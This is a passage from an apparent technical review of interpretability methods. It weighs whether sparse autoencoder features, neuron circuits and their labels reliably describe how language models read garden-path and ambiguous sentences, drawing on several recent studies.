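The circuit methods could address this, since the measure m can be something other than a difference between next words, such as the strength of Nikas and colleagues' direction or the preference for "Yes" when the model judges whether "We reached the bank" is ambiguous. If this signal depends on both readings, switching off the features for either a riverbank or a financial institution should weaken it, even though the sentence stays the same. In "We reached the river bank", switching on the financial features should strengthen it. If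 neither change has any effect, the signal probably comes from a surface cue, such as "bank" appearing without a word that narrows down its meaning.

SAE features often fail to separate the senses of a word, so garden-path sentences may be a better place to start. Gemma-2-2b has labelled subject and object detectors. A researcher could look for an ambiguity direction in the model, then test whether it responds when both groups of detectors are active at "bill" and weakens when either group is off.

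Zhang and colleagues' signal may not work this way. It is almost at full strength before layer 5 in models with around 30 layers, whereas features for word senses and grammatical roles seem to appear mostly in the middle and later layers of other models. If the same order holds within a single model, the signal appears too early to depend on those features. Nikas and colleagues' direction is most selective somewhat later, in the lower-middle layers, so it could more easily depend on them.

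## Are sparse autoencoder features the right units for describing a reading?

Most of the evidence on garden-path sentences depends on SAE features such as subject and object detectors. But an SAE is a separate network from the language model, and researchers could divide the same activations in other ways. Critics argue that SAEs ignore the links between tokens, that the model's own neurons may work just as well, that SAEs leave part of every activation unexplained, and that a feature's label can misdescribe what the feature does.

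### One token at a time

In "After the politician signed the bill", whether "bill" is an object depends on its relation to "signed", yet a standard SAE encodes the state at each token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this builds a false assumption into the method. Over a text of T tokens, SAE training minimises

Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ |fₜ| )

where fₜ is the list of feature activations at token t and λ sets the penalty for active features. In statistical terms, the penalty amounts to a prior, an assumption about the features before any data arrive:

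P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ Πₜ exp(−λ |fₜ|)

The product has one factor per token, so features at different tokens are independent under the prior. A transitive-verb feature at "signed" would not make an object feature at "bill" more likely. Real activations are far from independent. In the team's measurements, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the state at a token.

A prior is only a starting assumption, and an SAE can still learn features that tend to occur together. Lubana and colleagues nevertheless propose a method that takes context into account, Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into two parts:

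xₜ ≈ D pₜ + D nₜ

The code pₜ describes the part that is predictable from context. It is roughly a weighted average of the codes of earlier tokens, with an attention layer setting the weights. The code nₜ is an ordinary sparse code for the remaining, novel part. On web text, the two parts together explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2b's activations, as much as the best standard SAE.

### "The old man the boat"

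In "The old man the boat," "man" is the verb, though the sentence at first seems to be about an old man. Lubana and colleagues clustered the words of such sentences by the similarity of their codes. In their published examples, standard SAE codes grouped the words by the misleading parse, while the predictable codes grouped them by the correct one.

The team also compared 50 garden-path sentences written by GPT-5 with 50 unambiguous controls, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes within the subject, verb and object phrases and measured the cosine similarity between the averages. They reasoned that nobody can identify the correct parse before reading the object, so a suitable code must keep all the possible parses until then. They therefore expected the verb to be about as similar to the subject in a garden-path sentence as in a control, and more similar to the object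 than to the subject. The similarities for the predictable part were almost the same in both kinds of sentence, while those for standard SAEs and for the novel part varied widely.

These results don't clearly favour the predictable part. When Gemma processes "man", it has received only "The old man", where "man" is most likely a noun. An SAE that groups "old" with "man" may therefore be describing the model's state correctly. After "The sailors", a verb is more likely, so a code that tracks the model's reading should differ between the two sentences. If the code hardly differs, it may not represent the ambiguity.

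Averaging alone could also produce the expected pattern. If the predictable code were a plain average over all earlier tokens, whose own codes have nothing in common, the code at "old" would contain only "The", the code at "man" would contain "The" and "old", and the code at the second "the" would contain the first three words. The cosine similarity would then be 0.71 between "old" and "man" but 0.82 between "man" and "the". This places the verb closer to the start of the object phrase than to the subject, as it would in "The sailors man the boat", with the same numbers, even though these codes contain no grammar. The attention layer learns its weights and may do better. Adding sentences such as "The old man was asleep" would test this, because "man" belongs with the words before it there and the pattern should reverse if the codes track grammar.

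Similarity between codes also doesn't measure what a feature does. For example, two codes could share a word feature with an activation of 5, while one also has an object detector at 0.5 and the other has a subject detector at 0.5. Their cosine similarity would be 0.99, but they would support opposite readings, and the small difference between them could determine whether the model predicts a comma or "was".

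Lubana and colleagues leave systematic interventions to future work, but they did intervene in a different task, in which Gemma learned from a long random sequence which words could follow which. Editing the last state with the predictable code changed the next-word predictions as intended for four of nine words, and no other code did this for any word. The predictable part can therefore contain information that the model uses. For garden paths, a researcher could replace the predictable part at "boat" with the one from the control sentence and see whether the continuation changes.

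### Traces of earlier features

A standard SAE feature can also reflect earlier words, because attention has already brought them into the state that the SAE encodes. Hanna and Mueller's detector for possible ends of subordinate clauses couldn't work otherwise. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features also leave traces after they switch off. They measured how far the model's state extends along a feature's direction, both when the feature is active and τ tokens later:

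persistence(τ) = (value after τ tokens − average value) / (value when active − average value)

Half of the increase remains if the average is 1, the value when active is 5, and the value three tokens later is 3. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2b, traces of different features faded at very different rates. They faded faster when the researchers mixed sentences from unrelated documents, so some of the persistence reflects a document's topic rather than its grammar.

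Luo and colleagues built these traces into an SAE by giving each feature a memory:

new state = λ · previous state + (1 − λ) · new activation

Each feature has its own learned λ, and most features turned out to have short memories. The λ values add about 16,000 parameters in all, one per feature, while the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion for a dictionary of the same size. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead reserves a group of features for high-level information and trains them to stay consistent across tokens.

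If a subject detector is off at "bill", part of its direction may still be present in the state, and setting the feature to zero would leave that part in place. The objection about time therefore weakens the claim that a list of active features at each word amounts to a parse. It also weakens any conclusion that the model has dropped a reading based on that reading's features being off. It affects the clamping results much less, because those interventions changed Pythia's preferred continuation regardless of how the SAE handles time.

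### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret and circuits of neurons seemed too large. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that, with two changes to the usual method, circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were about as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features.

The first change concerns where to look. In simplified form, the MLP in a model like Llama computes

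h = SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x

output = W₃h

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the output, where W₃ has already mixed the neurons. The new study used h, in which each entry is the activity of one neuron. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar faithfulness.

The second change replaces integrated gradients, which needed ten backward passes here, with RelP, which needs one. RelP computes slopes in a version of the model with the attention weights, normalisation factors and SiLU gates frozen. It also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because otherwise the score would count the product twice. For example, if y = x · x and x = 3, the slope is 6, and multiplying it by x gives 18, twice the true value of 9. The researchers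 use the frozen version only to score neurons. They test the resulting circuits in the original model.

They used the subject–verb agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues, with 300 sentence pairs per task to choose neurons and 40 others to test them. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Removing those neurons destroyed almost all of the behaviour, so the circuit was also nearly complete. They used only MLP neurons as nodes in this test, so attention kept running normally. Results were similar for Gemma-2-2b, one of the two models in the garden-path study.

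A small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret. One neuron in the agreement circuit takes negative values on plural subjects in English and positive values on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". Its automatic descriptions mention the word "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts" but not plural subjects, so this is another case where automatic labelling misses syntax. The links are even harder to interpret, because it took about 100,000 of them to exceed 80% faithfulness. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

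Agreement is also an easier case than ambiguity, because only one verb form is correct. And the result may not extend to Pythia-70m, whose MLPs lack the multiplication step above. The researchers suggest this step may be one reason neurons work well in newer models.

The neuron results undermine the idea that the structure of a garden-path circuit, such as its 65 or 155 features, reflects how the model divides the task, because a search over neurons might give a different number of parts and a different diagram. They don't undermine the finding that Pythia's prediction depends on information about subjects and objects. That finding would be stronger if a neuron circuit for the same sentences also contained units for subjects and objects, since it would no longer depend on one choice of units. Gemma-2-2b would be a good model for this comparison.

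### The part that no feature explains

Neurons have a further advantage. They are the model's own activations, so there is no reconstruction and nothing left over. An SAE always leaves an error term:

x = x̂ + ε

The vector ε is the difference between the model's activation x and the SAE's reconstruction x̂. It can be large. When Lubana and colleagues tested standard SAEs on stories, web text and code, the SAEs left between 21% and 40% of the variance unexplained.

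Some of this error probably consists of features that the SAE never learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. The features the SAEs recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones. Garden-path sentences depend on uncommon structures, such as "fed" in a reduced relative clause, and an SAE might miss the features for these.

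Researchers testing a circuit have to decide whether to include the error terms. Suppose a model favours the comma by 2.0 logits, and removing every error term reduces this to 0.7. With a baseline of 0, a circuit containing all the features but no errors has a faithfulness of 0.35. Including the errors raises it to 1, but nearly two thirds of the behaviour then depends on vectors that nobody can interpret. Marks and colleagues found that removing errors in the residual stream badly damaged agreement performance, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. This makes sense because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed, whereas the other errors affect only what a single component adds.

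Removing the error terms may hurt performance because they contain information about the task, or because later layers fail on activations unlike any they received in training. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could take the error terms at "bill" from "After the politician rejected the bill" and insert them into the version with "signed". This would keep the activations closer to normal, so a stronger preference for the comma would show that the errors carry information about the verb or the structure.

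Changing a single feature doesn't require removing the error. The experimenter can add only the difference to the original activation:

x_new = x + (f_new − f_old) · d

Here d is the feature's direction. The rest of the activation, including ε, stays the same, so evidence that a subject detector can push the model towards "was" doesn't depend on how complete the SAE is.

Claims that a circuit is complete, or that something is missing from it, depend on whether sparse autoencoder features are the right units. Three of the four garden-path circuits recover less than a quarter of the full model's preference, and some of the missing influence may lie in the autoencoders' reconstruction errors. These errors could also contain structural information that Gemma uses both to choose a reading and to answer comprehension questions, even though the circuits for those two tasks share almost no features.

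### Good labels from random networks

Researchers often judge features by how well a written description predicts where they are active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score shows that the model has learned something. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described 100 features from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were those on which the feature was active.

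In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the two sets of scores overlapped across the layers. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

The result makes sense because even a random network usually gives the same word similar internal states. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "the", and a language model can describe it perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models were mostly active on one word or a few. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, which suggests that they represent something more abstract. The researchers argue that average interpretability scores can't establish that SAEs learn something from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn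 nothing from them.

For the garden-path circuits, this matters most in the early layers, because a random network can also produce the kind of word detectors found there. The subject, object and clause-end detectors in later layers are active on many different words, so a random network is less likely to produce them. The gap between trained and random models was also wider in small models such as Pythia-70m.

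Korznikov and colleagues made part of the SAE random instead of the model. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at a random value. In another, they fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine when a feature is active. In a third, the directions could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting values. On activations from Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3-8B, these SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones:

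| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row matters because it involves interventions. An SAE can support precise edits even if its directions stay close to random ones, so a successful edit doesn't prove that a feature is one of the model's own units. Hanna and Mueller's experiment could be repeated with such an SAE. If editing features that looked like subject detectors again reversed the model's preference, that would still show that the model uses information about subjects, but it would give no reason to prefer the original features over the new ones.

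### Labels and effects

A feature's label can also be wrong. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied features in Llama 3.1 8B that a language model had labelled. One feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, Llama wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's activity and effect both concerned words beginning with "coff", so they matched each other but not the label. Two features in other layers had the same label but behaved differently.

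The size of an intervention also matters. Without any change, the model completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. When the researchers turned up a tennis feature a little, the answer changed to soccer, and the model began to discuss tennis only when they turned the feature up further. Other features did behave as their labels suggested. For example, a grammatical feature was active on phrases such as "would have", and turning it up filled the model's answers with hypothetical statements. Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common mismatches are. Hanna and Mueller labelled their features by hand, which should avoid some of the errors of automatic labels.

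A feature can fail to activate on some texts that fit its description, even if the description is accurate for the texts that do activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature in an SAE for Gemma-2-2b. Of 1,347 features that were easy to describe, 82 were active on at most half of their new texts. Human judges found 79% of a set of 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the originals. On average, features in larger SAEs failed in this way more often. A subject detector may therefore miss some subjects, which is another reason not to treat its inactivity as evidence that the subject reading is absent.

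An SAE feature can have the right direction but fail to activate when it should. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a small artificial setting with known features. Among the SAE features whose directions closely matched a known feature, 9% were never active when that known feature was present. In a degraded SAE, the figure reached 77%. Ablating such a feature therefore has no effect.

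Interventions can show that the labelled features affect which reading Pythia favours, which labels and similarity scores cannot. But a feature that only promotes "was" would pass the clamping test as easily as a subject detector. A plural noun would distinguish the two, because a subject detector at "bills" in "After the politician signed the bills" should favour "were" over "was". Until someone runs a test like this, the evidence that these features can change which continuation is more likely is stronger than the evidence that they represent grammatical subjects. The case for SAE features is weaker for word meaning, since the same feature is often the most active for different senses of a word, and a label such as "bank" then doesn't show which sense the model is using.
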